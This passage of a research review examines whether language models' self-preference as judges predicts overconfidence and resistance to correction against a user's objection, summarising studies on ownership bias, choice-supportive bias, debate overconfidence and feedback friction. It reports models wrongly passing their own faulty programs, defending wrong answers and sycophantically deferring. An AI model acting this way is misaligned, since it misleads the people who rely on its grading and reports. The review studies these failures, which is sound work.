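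If familiarity causes self-preference, a model in a dispute would trust people less when their writing is unfamiliar, whatever their authority. Suppose the engineer types "drops last inv when odd, pls fix". The model would give this too little weight, and would give more to the same claim written as "The function omits the final invoice when the total is odd". It would also give too much weight to a false objection in smooth, model-like prose, which is sycophancy. So the same cause could make a model overconfident against one user and too compliant with the next, especially if the second user had another model write the message.

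However, judging an objection is different from choosing between two answers. A model can prefer one of two essays for its wording without using wording to decide whether an invoice is missing. None of the perplexity results test whether a preference for wording affects how a model judges an objection.

### Mistakes the model cannot see

A model that missed an error when it wrote an answer may miss it again when it grades the answer. Suppose the model wrongly assumed that every invoice has a partner. It would write a function that doesn't handle unpaired invoices, then judge the function complete because it was still making the same assumption. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes this risk in medicine, where a GPT-based judge may give high scores to clinical text containing errors that GPT models systematically miss.

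The most extreme case in Pombal and colleagues' data may be partly of this kind. GPT-5 wrongly passed 38% of the tests that its own programs failed, compared with an average of 1.9% for unrelated models' programs, a ratio of 20. But stronger models make subtler mistakes. About 65% of GPT-5's failed tests were in programs that the twelve judges assessed with an average accuracy below 70%, compared with 19% for the small Gemma 3 4B. When five judges from different developers decided by majority vote, the ratio for GPT-5's programs fell to about 4.

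Subtle mistakes probably don't fully explain self-preference. On tests that both GPT-5 and a similarly capable model had failed, GPT-5 was between 5 and 12 times as likely to accept its own program as the other model's, although each estimate is based on fewer than 250 tests. GPT-5 could be favoring the program because it is its own, but a repeated misreading of the task would have the same effect. If GPT-5 misread the task when writing, it may misread it the same way when checking, and would then reject a program based on a different misreading.

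Comparing answers that contain the same mistake can separate the two. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* did roughly this by comparing responses with the same wrong final answer, and three judges still favored their own. A blind spot about the conclusion can't explain that preference, but a blind spot about a step in the reasoning might.

If a model can't see some of its own mistakes, its choices as a judge and in disputes would be linked even if it had no attachment to its work. Suppose it writes 100 wrong functions, and on a second look it can see the mistake in 50 of them but not in the other 50. As a judge, it picks its own function 90% of the time when it can't see the mistake and 20% of the time when it can. When someone objects, it keeps its function 80% of the time when it can't see the mistake and 20% of the time when it can. The two choices are independent within each group,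 but they are correlated across all 100 functions because both are more common when the model can't see the mistake.

| | Number of functions | Kept after the objection | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favored as a judge | 55 | 38 | 69% |
| Not favored as a judge | 45 | 12 | 27% |

The grading test would be quite useful to the engineer here, since the model is more than twice as likely to wrongly defend a function it favors as one it doesn't. But the numbers would be the same if another model had written functions with the same mistakes.

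A blind spot makes the model overconfident only if the model also double counts, by treating a second reading that finds nothing wrong as independent evidence. How overconfident it becomes therefore depends on how well it allows for mistakes it can't see.

The engineer can get around a blind spot by supplying what the model lacks, such as output that is missing the last invoice. Just saying "that's wrong" gives the model nothing new to examine. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), judges assessed claims either alone or together with the material needed to check them. On one benchmark, the worst judge with the material had a balanced accuracy of 77.5%, while the best judge without it had 58.7%. Guessing gives 50%. If a blind spot is the cause, the model's confidence should drop sharply when the engineer shows it the output.

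### Being told whose work it is

A judge may also respond to a statement about who wrote a text, or about which model the judge is, whatever the text is like. Lehr and colleagues found that on ChatGPT's website, GPT-4o matched pleasant words to its own name and unpleasant ones to a rival's 90% to 98% of the time. Through OpenAI's programming interface, where the model was not told what it was, the rate was 51% to 53%, close to chance. Telling it that it was ChatGPT brought the rate back above 90%. When told it was Gemini or Claude, GPT-4o favored the rival almost every time, and the rate fell below 1%.

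The assigned identity also affected ratings of a person. Lehr and colleagues had models assess a job candidate who praised one model and dismissed another. When GPT-4o was told it was ChatGPT, it gave a rating of 5.17 on a seven-point scale to the candidate who praised GPT and 4.98 to the one who praised Gemini. When it was told it was Gemini, it rated the candidate who praised Gemini slightly higher (5.12 against 5.05). Of their experiments, this one comes closest to testing how a model treats a person who criticizes it, but the differences are small and could reflect a reward for praise as easily as a penalty for criticism.

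Instructions to be neutral hardly changed the results, which Lehr and colleagues take as evidence that self-preference is not mere role-playing. That seems only partly convincing, since a model given those instructions could still be playing a role, such as a neutral Gemini. Whether it is role-playing matters more for whether it sincerely believes it is right than for what it does to the engineer's code.

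In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of labels on newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. To remove differences in writing style, they had each of ten models choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, then had all ten judge the choices. A simple classifier identified which model had made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, so the models' choices differed systematically.

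Without labels, seven of the ten models gave their own selections higher average scores. After Chae and colleagues adjusted for selection quality and judge strictness, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores, the advantage was 0.003 points on a seven-point scale. An advantage this small weakens the familiarity account a little, because familiarity might lead models to favor combinations they would choose themselves. But people had written every sentence on the list, so a model may not have found its own selection any more predictable than the others. The design also removed most of what a judge could use to recognize its own work.

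The bias returned when selections were labeled by author. Labeling a selection "your own selection" instead of the work of "another language model" raised its score by 0.43 points, regardless of who had made it. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for work labeled as its own but barely changed them for work labeled as another model's. GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores for work labeled as another model's. Six judges raised scores under the first label and lowered them under the second. In a second test, on research proposals, the "own" label raised scores for novelty and overall quality but lowered them for feasibility, so the label doesn't raise every score.

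In a conversation, the function is always labeled as the model's own because it appears in the model's turn. Claude's pattern should carry over to the engineer's objection, because it depends on the function being the model's own. GPT-5.5's may not, because the engineer isn't another language model. Chae and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges favored text labeled as an expert's or a human's over text labeled as a language model's, so a model might even favor a person's objection. Both experiments measured ratings or word choices, and neither included an objection. Other experiments have directly tested whether text appearing in the model's own turn also raises its confidence.

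### What would tell the causes apart?

The causes can act together, but they have different implications for the conjecture. Blind spots give the clearest reason to expect that anonymous grading will identify the answers a model wrongly defends, but they don't require the model to favor itself. Labels that show the judge which answer is its own do involve the self, but the standard grading test hides them. A test that includes these labels might therefore better predict how the model behaves in disputes, although it would be a worse way to grade.

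| Cause | Predicted link to overconfidence against people | Observation that would tell it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Self-recognition | Acts in every chat, including for models that look impartial in blind grading | With no author stated, the model defends text it identifies as its own more than equally predictable text with the same mistake |
| Familiarity | Too little weight on unusual human phrasing, too much on fluent objections | Rewording an objection in the model's own style changes its confidence, whoever is said to have written it |
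| Shared blind spots | The wrong answers a model favors as a judge are the ones it defends | The link is just as strong for another model's answer with the same mistake, and fades when the person shows the evidence |
| Labels and identity | Acts whenever the conversation attributes the answer to the model, and blind grading misses it | Changing only the stated author of the same answer changes the model's confidence |

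## Are models more confident in an answer because it is theirs?

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested whether a model is more confident in an answer that appears to be its own. They showed models the same answer to the same question, either in the assistant's turn (the model's own) or in the user's, and asked how likely it was to be correct. The models were more confident when the answer was in the assistant's turn, which the paper calls ownership bias.

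The engineer could run a rough version of this test herself by asking the model to rate its confidence in the function it has just written, then pasting the function into a new conversation and asking again. If the rating is 90% the first time and 70% the second, the difference can't come from the code, which is the same in both conversations.

### The same answer in two places

The main experiment used six open models from 2024 and 2025, a smaller and a larger one from each of three families. The questions came from MMLU, a standard test of knowledge in 57 subjects with four options per question. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented each option in turn as the answer, so each model rated one right answer and three wrong ones for every question.

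They measured confidence in three ways. They asked the model whether the answer was correct and recorded the probability it gave to the word "true". They also asked it for a percentage. Finally, they had it pick one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", which they converted to numbers. The table gives the rise in average confidence, in percentage points, when the answer moves from the user's turn to the assistant's.

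| Model | Probability of "true" | Stated percentage | Chosen phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.4 | 8.1 | 23.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 16.4 | 19.5 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 7.0 | 35.4 | 46.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.2 | 12.1 | 27.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 15.8 | 32.1 | 19.8 |
| Average | 15.8 | 18.1 | 26.8 |

All 18 differences are statistically significant, but their size depends a lot on how confidence is measured. Qwen3 30B has the smallest bias of the six models by the probability of "true" and the largest by the other two methods. Llama 3.1 70B shows hardly any bias when it states its confidence, yet its probabilities shift by 11 points. Because the methods rank the models differently, it will be harder to compare ownership bias with the models' self-preference as judges.

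The effect also appears outside multiple-choice tests. On school math problems, questions about common misconceptions, and MMLU questions without the list of options, the average rise in confidence was between 7.5 and 19.6 points. GPT-5.2, a commercial model from late 2025, was 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points more confident in MMLU answers that appeared in its own turn. On the math problems, however, the stated confidence of Qwen3 30B and Gemma 3 27B rose by about 3 points at most, perhaps because a model that can work out the answer relies less on who gave it.

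### Is the extra confidence a mistake?

Higher confidence would be an improvement if the models had been too modest to begin with. To check this, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues computed expected calibration error, which is easiest to follow with two bins. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 90% confidence to 60 of its answers, and 45 of those (75%) are right, a gap of 15 points. It gives 60% confidence to the other 40, and 26 of those (65%) are right, a gap of 5 points. Then:

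expected calibration error = 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 points

The model is underconfident in the second bin, so if the gaps kept their signs, the result would be 0.6 × 15 − 0.4 × 5, or 7 points of overconfidence. The paper uses ten bins instead of two.

On MMLU the calibration error was higher in the assistant's turn for every model and every method, although three of the 18 differences were not significant. The average increase was 9.8 points for the probability of "true", 17.9 for percentages and 26.1 for phrases.

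Another result shows the direction of the error, which these figures don't. Exactly one of the four options is right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The average total ranged from 135% to 243%, depending on the method, when the answers were in the user's turn, and from 198% to 315% when they were in the assistant's. So the models were overconfident in both positions, and more so about answers in their own turn.

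The bias was most visible on wrong answers. Models gave some of them almost no chance of being right when the answer appeared in the user's turn, but as much as a 60% chance when it appeared in their own.

### Most of the overconfidence comes from training

Developers first train a base model to continue text, then train it further to follow instructions and hold conversations, a stage called post-training. A chat template is the formatting that divides a conversation into turns. To separate the effects of post-training and the template, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared each base model with its post-trained version, which they prompted both with and without the template. In this comparison, they took confidence directly from the probabilities of the four answer letters.

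The average calibration error rose from 6.2 points for the base models to 19.3 after post-training and 22.0 with the template added. Post-training therefore accounts for 13.1 points of the 15.8-point increase, even though it also raised accuracy from 68% to 72%. One possible reason, from earlier work that the paper cites, is that the reward models used in training tend to give higher scores to confident answers, whether or not they are right.

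The template had a less consistent effect when the researchers asked the models about their confidence explicitly. Adding it improved calibration in three of the six models when confidence was measured as the probability the model gave to "true".

A model could therefore be far too confident in an argument with the engineer without having any ownership bias. If post-training makes a model overconfident about everything, it will be overconfident in disputes too.

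### Presenting the answer as the user's

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose a simple remedy. After the model has answered, the developer puts the answer in a user message and asks for the model's confidence there. This needs no retraining. The average calibration errors on MMLU, in points, were:

| | Probability of "true" | Stated percentage | Chosen phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.6 | 39.3 | 34.0 |
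| Chat model, answer in its own turn | 28.8 | 60.8 | 50.1 |
| Chat model, answer in the user's turn | 19.0 | 42.9 | 24.0 |

The remedy closes about half of the gap between the chat models and the base models on the first measure and most of it on the second. On the third, it leaves the chat models better calibrated than the base models.

Part of this improvement may just come from lower confidence ratings. A model that gives each of four options 80% has a calibration error of 55 points, because only 25% of the options are right. Lowering every rating to 60% cuts the error to 35 points, though the model is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

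The Brier score is a stricter test. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Someone who gave every option 25% without reading the question would score 0.19. With the remedy, the models averaged 0.21, 0.35 and 0.18 on the three measures, which is slightly better than 0.19 on the third measure and worse on the other two. Some models did much better, such as Llama 3.1 70B, which scored 0.12 when measured by the probability of "true".

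Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, tried a related remedy on GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. They asked each model for its confidence on a question before asking separately for the answer, which also reduced overconfidence. In their tests, telling a model to answer as an expert or a layman changed its confidence but not its accuracy. Stated confidence seems to respond to many kinds of framing, and authorship may be just one of them.

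### Answers the model never chose

The MMLU experiment put each option in the assistant's turn, including those the model would never have picked. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues explain the bias by suggesting that a model treats any answer it gave as one it must have been confident in, since otherwise it would have given a different one. That is a fairly good assumption in ordinary use. The chat models picked the right option 73% of the time when they chose for themselves, but the options placed in their turn were right only 25% of the time. A model that relies on this assumption will therefore look more overconfident in the experiment than in ordinary use.

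*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that ten models rated the same content as more correct when it appeared in their own turn in the conversation. The effect was strongest when the models had actually produced the content, so the bias could also be stronger in use.

The two prompts differ in wording as well as in the position of the answer. The question is about "your answer" in the assistant version and "the answer" in the user version, so some of the effect may come from the word "your".

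The user in these prompts presents a multiple-choice question "(with answer)" without expressing an opinion or disagreeing with anyone. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues contrast their result with sycophancy, which should make a model more confident in the user's answer than in its own. But these prompts give a model little to defer to, because the user hasn't taken a position. The model might rate option B quite differently if the user wrote "I'm sure it's B". So the same model could have an ownership bias before a user objects and be sycophantic afterward.

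Even so, a model that starts out overconfident can become more overconfident after someone disagrees with it. The model in the earlier example is right 80% of the time and should be 63% confident after the engineer objects. If ownership bias has raised its starting confidence to 96%, giving her objection the correct weight lowers it only to 91%. The model was 16 points overconfident before the objection and is 28 points overconfident after it. A model might also give the objection too little weight because it can see that it gave the answer, which is choice-supportive bias, but this calculation assumes it doesn't.

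### Two debaters who both expect to win

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They’ll Win*, measured how confident models are when they face an opponent. They held 60 debates on policy questions, each between two of ten models available by early 2025. In each of the three rounds, both models privately bet between 0 and 100 on their own victory. The average bet rose from 72.9% in the first round to 83.3% in the last.

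Only one side can win, so the two chances must add up to 100%. If one debater bets 80% and the other 70%, their bets add up to 50 points too many. The bets alone aren't enough to tell which debater is overconfident. The first may really have an 80% chance, in which case the second is overconfident by all 50 points. But the win rate averaged over both sides is always 50%, so the average debater was overconfident by about 23 points at the start and 33 at the end. These averages don't depend on who won, so they hold even though the panel of AI judges that decided the debates was unreliable.

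A single debate between two confident sides would be weaker evidence of overconfidence. Two poker players with good hands can both reasonably expect to win, because neither sees the other's cards. Over many games, though, well-calibrated players' estimates would still average 50%. Debaters also have less private information than poker players, since both sides see the same speeches. Yet in 61.7% of the debates, both sides bet at least 75%.

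A debater's high bet might reflect confidence that it is the better model. Prasad and Nguyen therefore had models debate copies of themselves, and in another condition also told each model that its chance of winning was exactly 50%.

| Opponent | Average bet in the first round | Average bet in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Another model | 72.9% | 83.3% |
| A copy of itself | 64.1% | 75.2% |
| A copy of itself, with the 50% odds stated | 50.0% | 57.1% |

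Telling the models that their odds of winning were even removed all of their initial overconfidence but only about a third of the later rise in confidence, so they still ended the debate overconfident. The debate itself raised their confidence, most likely because they gave more weight to their own arguments than to their opponent's.

In a fourth condition, the copies could see each other's bets, and confidence still rose. This result is hard to compare with the other conditions because the paper's main text describes the 50% odds as implied, while the prompt it prints states them outright, and because a copy could use a visible bet to bluff.

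Even the private bets don't purely reflect how likely a model thought it was to win, because the prompts included rules for how bets paid out. For example, if a bet of 80 won or lost 80 points, a model that thought it had a 51% chance of winning should bet 100. Payoffs could explain some of the high bets, but they don't easily explain why models that began at 50% raised their bets.

The debates also differ from the engineer's case. Models debated other models, and the researchers assigned the sides, so no debater was defending a conclusion it had reached itself. A model can be confident of winning a debate even if it judges its side to be wrong. Its bet is a forecast of its own success, like an agent's forecast that it will complete a task, but the engineer needs to know how confident the model is that the function works.

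### Does any discussion raise confidence?

Models can also become more confident in answers that weren't originally theirs. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two models, one of them Qwen3, debated questions about cause and effect. As ownership bias would suggest, a model that defended its answer didn't lose confidence. But a model that switched to its opponent's answer usually became considerably more confident. The prompts told the models to be confident, which may partly explain these results.

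High confidence also didn't always stop the models from changing their answers. In 577 cases, the first speaker gave a wrong answer with more than 90% confidence, and the debate then corrected it.

*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) argues that copies of a model become more confident when they debate because they sycophantically reassure each other. In its most extreme case, a Ministral model reported 98.1% average confidence on hard math problems but got only 14.4% of them right. Debate also made confidence less informative. Qwen was 4.2 points more confident in right answers than in wrong ones when it revised its work alone, but only 1.4 points more when it debated copies of itself. If this explanation is right, a model could be overconfident because others agree with it, and that cause would be absent when an engineer disagrees.

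*More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) found that models' confidence in the second round of a debate correlated at 0.69 with their confidence in the first, but at only 0.10 with being right. Answers held with at least 90% confidence were right about 58% of the time, compared with 63% for those held with 60% to 70% confidence. The models stayed confident without good reason, but this may be because the same questions looked easy in both rounds, regardless of who had answered them.

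### Is this the same bias as in grading?

Others have found that models are biased in grading, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a bias in confidence as well. The debate results are consistent with this, though less direct. Neither study measured how much its models favor their own answers as judges, so neither shows whether the two biases are correlated.

Two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B, appear both in Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' experiment and in the tests with the evaluator quality baseline in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* On knowledge questions, the 70B model had the larger surplus for its own wrong answers (7.3 points, against 0.3 for the 8B model), but the 8B model had the larger ownership bias on MMLU by all three measures. This is the opposite of what the conjecture predicts. However, two models are far too few for a correlation, and on the math problems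 the 70B model had the larger ownership bias by one of the measures.

A model could plausibly have one of the two biases without the other, because a judge in a blind grading test sees both answers in the user's message, where Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues put an answer to remove ownership bias.

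## Do models resist correction more when the work is their own?

A model that is overconfident in its own answer may still drop it when someone objects. Kumaran and colleagues gave models advice that contradicted their answers, and tested whether the models were less likely to change an answer when they could see it.

### Showing or hiding the first answer

A language model has access to an earlier answer only if that answer is in its input. Researchers can therefore record a model's answer and confidence, then ask the question again as if the model had never answered, which they can't do with people. The main experiment did this with Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from 2025.

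1. The model chose between two possible latitudes for a city, and the researchers recorded its choice and its confidence. It was right on about 76% of such questions.
2. They asked the same question again, in a conversation that either showed the first answer or had "xx" in its place.
3. The new prompt also gave advice from the invented language model described earlier, along with its stated accuracy. This adviser agreed with the first answer, contradicted it, or had its own answer blanked out ("neutral" advice).
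4. The model gave a final answer, and the researchers measured its confidence in its first choice, even if it had now switched.

When the adviser contradicted the model's first answer, the model switched in 39.2% of cases if it could see that answer and in 85.0% if it couldn't. With neutral advice, it never switched when the answer was visible and switched about 12% of the time when the answer was hidden. Kumaran and colleagues call this tendency to stick with a visible answer choice-supportive bias.

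When a model can't see its first answer, it answers from scratch after receiving the advice, so it isn't really revising that answer. Ordinary chats, including the engineer's, are more like the condition where the model can see its first answer, because its earlier replies stay in the conversation.

The model should switch when the adviser is more accurate than it is. At 76% confidence, it should follow advisers rated at 80%, 90% or 100% and ignore those rated at 50%, 60% or 70%, so it should switch about half the time. By this rough standard, Gemma switched a little too rarely when it could see its answer and much too often when it couldn't.

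When its initial answer was hidden, Gemma often switched even if the adviser's stated accuracy was 50%, no better than a coin toss. At that accuracy, it was more likely to switch than stay unless its initial confidence was above 77%. When the stated accuracy was 70%, its initial confidence had to be 96% for it to be more likely to stay, although 70% should have been enough.

### How confident are models after the advice?

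For each condition, Kumaran and colleagues subtracted the confidence that Bayes' rule gives from the model's final confidence in its first answer. The table shows the average difference for the three models they compared with Bayes' rule. Positive numbers mean overconfidence. The table uses percentage points, so 21.0 is +0.210 on the paper's scale.

| Adviser | First answer | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o |
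|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Hidden | 0.1 | −7.9 | −15.4 |
| Neutral | Shown | 21.0 | 14.4 | 13.6 |
| Agrees | Hidden | 5.1 | 2.7 | −1.5 |
| Agrees | Shown | 9.0 | 6.9 | 4.7 |
| Disagrees | Hidden | −30.0 | −33.8 | −31.2 |
| Disagrees | Shown | 8.6 | 0.7 | −25.0 |

Neutral advice gives the model no new information, so its confidence shouldn't change. But Gemma 3 12B's confidence rose by 21 points when it could see its answer. Double counting would produce a smaller rise, since a model with 76% confidence that mistook its own answer for the independent opinion of an equally accurate model would rise by 15 points, to 91%.

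When the adviser disagreed and the answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence fell on average 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule warrants. A model that should drop from 80% to 63%, as in the dispute with the engineer, would instead drop to about 37% and switch its answer. Advice that agreed with Gemma moved its confidence only 1.1 times as much as it should have.

Seeing its own answer makes the model overconfident, while hearing opposing advice makes it underconfident. When both biases are present in Gemma 3 12B, the first is slightly stronger, leaving the model 8.6 points overconfident. Once the effect of seeing the answer is subtracted, the model still overreacts to opposing advice, changing its confidence by 2.0 times the warranted amount.

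The balance differs in other models. Gemma 3 27B's confidence was almost exactly what it should have been after an adviser disagreed with its visible answer. GPT-4o ended up 25 points underconfident, and switched almost as often with its answer visible (83.8%) as with it hidden (87.9%). The reasoning model o1-preview behaved more like the Gemma models, switching in 36.2% of cases with its answer visible and 81.8% with it hidden, but OpenAI doesn't provide the probabilities needed to measure its confidence. A small DeepSeek model couldn't use the advice at all, and switched more often when the adviser agreed than when the adviser disagreed.

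GPT-4o's results count against the conjecture. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that GPT-4o favors its own answers as a judge. It also shows a clear choice-supportive bias under neutral advice, where seeing its own answer adds 29 points to its confidence. Under opposing advice, however, seeing its answer adds only 6 points, and the model abandons that answer much too easily. A model's bias toward its own answer can therefore mostly disappear when it meets an objection.

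The ordering of the three models slightly supports the conjecture. The model that was most overconfident with neutral advice was also the most overconfident when contradicted, and GPT-4o was the least overconfident in both cases. But three models would fall in the same order by chance one time in six.

### Does it matter that the answer is the model's own?

The bias could have duller explanations than a preference for the model's own answer, and Kumaran and colleagues tested three possibilities.

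Gemma was rereading the question, not merely copying the letter it saw in the conversation. The researchers tested this by asking it which of two numbers is even, a question it always got right, and replacing its visible answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed this planted answer in 74.5% of cases, but changed its real answers in only 8.8%.

Another possibility is that text in the prompt outweighs knowledge from training. In the main experiment, the visible answer was in the prompt but the latitudes were not. To test this, the researchers listed 400 invented cities and their latitudes in the prompt. The model still switched less often when it could see its answer (17.2% against 33.2%).

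Finally, Kumaran and colleagues told the model that the visible answer came from another language model of similar size, and the bias disappeared. The model switched in 33.2% of cases when it could see the answer and 31.3% when it couldn't. They conclude that the bias occurs only when the answer is the model's own.

That conclusion is plausible, but the new prompt changed more than the author's name. It also described the other model's accuracy as unknown, whereas the original prompt didn't mention Gemma's own accuracy. Ignoring an answer from a source of unknown accuracy is reasonable, whoever the source is. Gemma seems to have ignored the other model's answer completely, even though it gave too much weight to the adviser, which was also a language model but had a stated accuracy. A better control would have attributed the visible answer to a model that is right 76% of the time.

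Newer models also respond to being told that a view is theirs. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer 78 moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale. They then showed each model a position it hadn't chosen and described it as a previous answer from the model itself, the user or another AI. Models generally moved further toward the position when the prompt called it their own. Since they hadn't chosen the position, the label alone must have had an effect.

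Moral dilemmas have no answer key, so this movement can't count as overconfidence. It also may not carry over to factual questions. In another experiment, Wang and Koch found that models moved more in response to arguments for nearby moral positions than for distant ones, but this pattern mostly disappeared on factual questions, where Qwen-3.7-Max didn't move at all.

### A human adviser might have more influence

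Kumaran's adviser was supposedly another language model, but the engineer is a person. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, found that whether advice comes from a person or a model can make a large difference, depending on how the prompt describes the person. They gave four models yes/no questions and told them that nine experts, nine friends or nine other language models had all given the same answer. These answers were invented, and half were wrong.

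Without advice, the models answered 10% to 12% of the reading questions wrong. This rose only to 16.0% when nine other language models supposedly supported the wrong answer, but to 36.5% when experts did. Friends had about as much influence as the language models.

In another test, models were shown a disagreement between one human and one language model. When a model then changed its answer to a reading question, it moved toward the human's answer 91% of the time if the prompt described that person as an expert, but only 40% of the time if it described them as a friend.

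An engineer whom the model takes for an expert would therefore probably have more influence than Kumaran's adviser, and a user who gives no credentials might not. But these prompts didn't show models an answer of their own, so we can't tell from them how much of a choice-supportive bias would remain when a person disagrees. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) comes closer to testing this, because in one version the model commits to an answer before the challenge. In that version too, a credible outside source swayed models far more often than the user's own belief did.

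### Accepting a fix to its own draft

The experiments so far gave models an opposing answer but no reason to believe it. The engineer might instead send a corrected version of the function and ask whether to use it. Guey and Bougault (2026) tested this kind of correction in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*. Their study is the closest existing test of whether models that favor their own work as judges also resist corrections to it.

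The study used IFEval, a set of 541 writing tasks with instructions that a program can check, such as writing everything in capital letters or including a particular word. It kept drafts that broke an instruction and had models generate small edits to repair them. The IFEval program then confirmed which edits fixed the problem without breaking another instruction. Since no model judged the edits, self-preference couldn't affect which ones counted as good fixes.

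Each draft got one such fix. The model that wrote the draft accepted or rejected the fix in the same conversation, where the draft still appeared as its own turn. A different model judged the same fix in a new conversation that presented the text neutrally as a draft. Neither model was told that the program had approved the fix. If models resist correction more when the work is their own, the models that wrote the drafts should reject more fixes than the other models do.

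Models rejected slightly fewer good fixes when the draft was their own. Across 85 drafts, they rejected 15.3%, compared with 20.4% for fresh models, a difference of −5.1 points (95% confidence interval −12.9 to +2.7). In an earlier pilot with 27 drafts, both groups accepted 84.0% of the good fixes.

| Author of the draft | Drafts | Rejected by author | Rejected by fresh models | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
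| GPT-4o mini | 34 | 13.7% | 8.8% | +4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 19 | 17.5% | 15.8% | +1.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 19 | 15.8% | 29.8% | −14.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13 | 15.4% | 43.6% | −28.2 |

The gaps for individual models are hard to interpret because the fresh model always came from a different family. If Llama rejects 15% of good fixes to anyone's draft, and the models that judged its drafts happen to be strict, the gap is −28 points with no effect of authorship. The gap is the same if Llama usually rejects 44% of good fixes but rejects fewer when the draft is its own. Guey and Bougault favor the first explanation because all the models rejected close to 15% of good fixes to their own drafts, while the fresh models' rates vary widely.

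Averaging over the four families doesn't fully control for differences in strictness between models. GPT-4o mini wrote 40% of the drafts, but if the fresh models were rotated evenly, it judged only about 20% of them as a fresh model. If it is generally a lenient editor, it lowers the rejection rate for models judging their own drafts more than the rate for fresh models, which could hide some defensiveness. Guey and Bougault suggest having every other family judge each draft. Having the same model judge its draft again in a new conversation would be a more direct control, because its strictness would stay the same.

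If the comparison were clean, the confidence interval would rule out more than about 3 points of extra resistance from models judging fixes to their own work. But the fresh models' strictness can shift the whole interval, so the paper's more cautious limit of about 13 points is the better one to use. With an effect that large, a model might reject a third of good fixes to its own work where a fresh model rejects a fifth, and the engineer would certainly notice that difference.

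A model might also have good reasons to reject a fix that the program approved. One edit, for example, added a required name to a limerick but ruined its rhyme scheme. When models rejected edits to their own drafts, they gave a flaw in the edit as the reason in 38 of 39 cases and a preference for the original in only one. However, GPT-4o mini sorted these reasons, and a model defending its draft could also find a flaw to point to.

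Llama 3.3 70B allows a small direct comparison with grading. It had the largest surplus on knowledge questions (23 points) of the 11 judges in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, but it accepted fixes to its own drafts about as readily as the other three models accepted fixes to theirs. The tasks are very different, so a bias in grading knowledge answers could still show up in disputes about knowledge.

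Guey and Bougault chose four models below the frontier because the best models make too few mistakes on IFEval to study. The fixes were also simple, and nobody argued for them.

### When correct feedback doesn't help

Some models fail to use good feedback even after many attempts. In *FEEDBACK FRICTION*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had five models from Meta's Llama and Anthropic's Claude families solve problems in math, science and general knowledge. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini, which had the right answer and, where available, a full solution, explained the mistake but was not allowed to reveal the answer. The solver could then try again, for up to ten rounds.

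Accuracy rose quickly in the first two to four rounds and then leveled off below the target, the accuracy a model would reach if it used all the good feedback. On AIME, a high-school math competition, even the best solvers stayed 15% to 25% short. Jiang and colleagues had another model classify the errors that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended reasoning, still made on four of the tests. Between 63% and 100% of these errors came from failing to use clear and accurate feedback, and most of the rest came from bad feedback.

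Detailed feedback helped much more than only saying that the answer was wrong. Llama 4 Maverick scored 73.3% on AIME with explanations from GPT-4.1 mini, 26.7 points higher than without them.

Part of the problem is that models repeat rejected answers. On a question with four options, a model that never repeats a rejected answer must get it right by the fourth attempt, but solver models often returned to the same one or two options for many rounds. To prevent this, Jiang and colleagues had two Llama models generate 25 answers per round and discarded any the model had already tried. This helped, but the models still fell short of the target, so they also had trouble finding the right answer even when they couldn't repeat a wrong one.

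Jiang and colleagues claim to rule out overconfidence as an explanation for why models resist correction. They measured confidence as the average probability a model gave to each word of its first answer. On five-digit multiplication, confidence didn't correlate significantly with accuracy after feedback. On four other tests with Llama 4 Scout, more confident first answers were more often right, but confidence was a poor guide to how much the model improved.

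The multiplication result is the better evidence because Scout got only about 2% of those problems right at first, so confident and unconfident answers had equal room to improve. On the other tests, a group of answers that is already 90% right can gain at most 10 points, which makes it hard to tell whether a small gain reflects resistance to correction or just few remaining errors.

Jiang's measure of confidence is also weak, because a model can assign high probability to every next word in a fluent calculation without being confident in the result. Kumaran and colleagues measured confidence at the point where the model names its choice, and that measure predicted switching very well. Jiang's result therefore counts against a link between fluent, high-probability answers and resistance, but it is weaker evidence about whether a model that is overconfident in its conclusion resists correction.

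The experiment doesn't test the effect of authorship, because the prompt always described the earlier attempts as the solver's own and no solver received feedback on another model's attempts. The prompt also didn't mention that the feedback came from a model with the answer key, which left some reason to doubt the feedback. In one example, Llama 4 Scout kept answering that wheat began the Green Revolution, and cited the plant breeder Norman Borlaug. The answer key had a different answer, but wheat is a reasonable one.

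### Why do the results differ?

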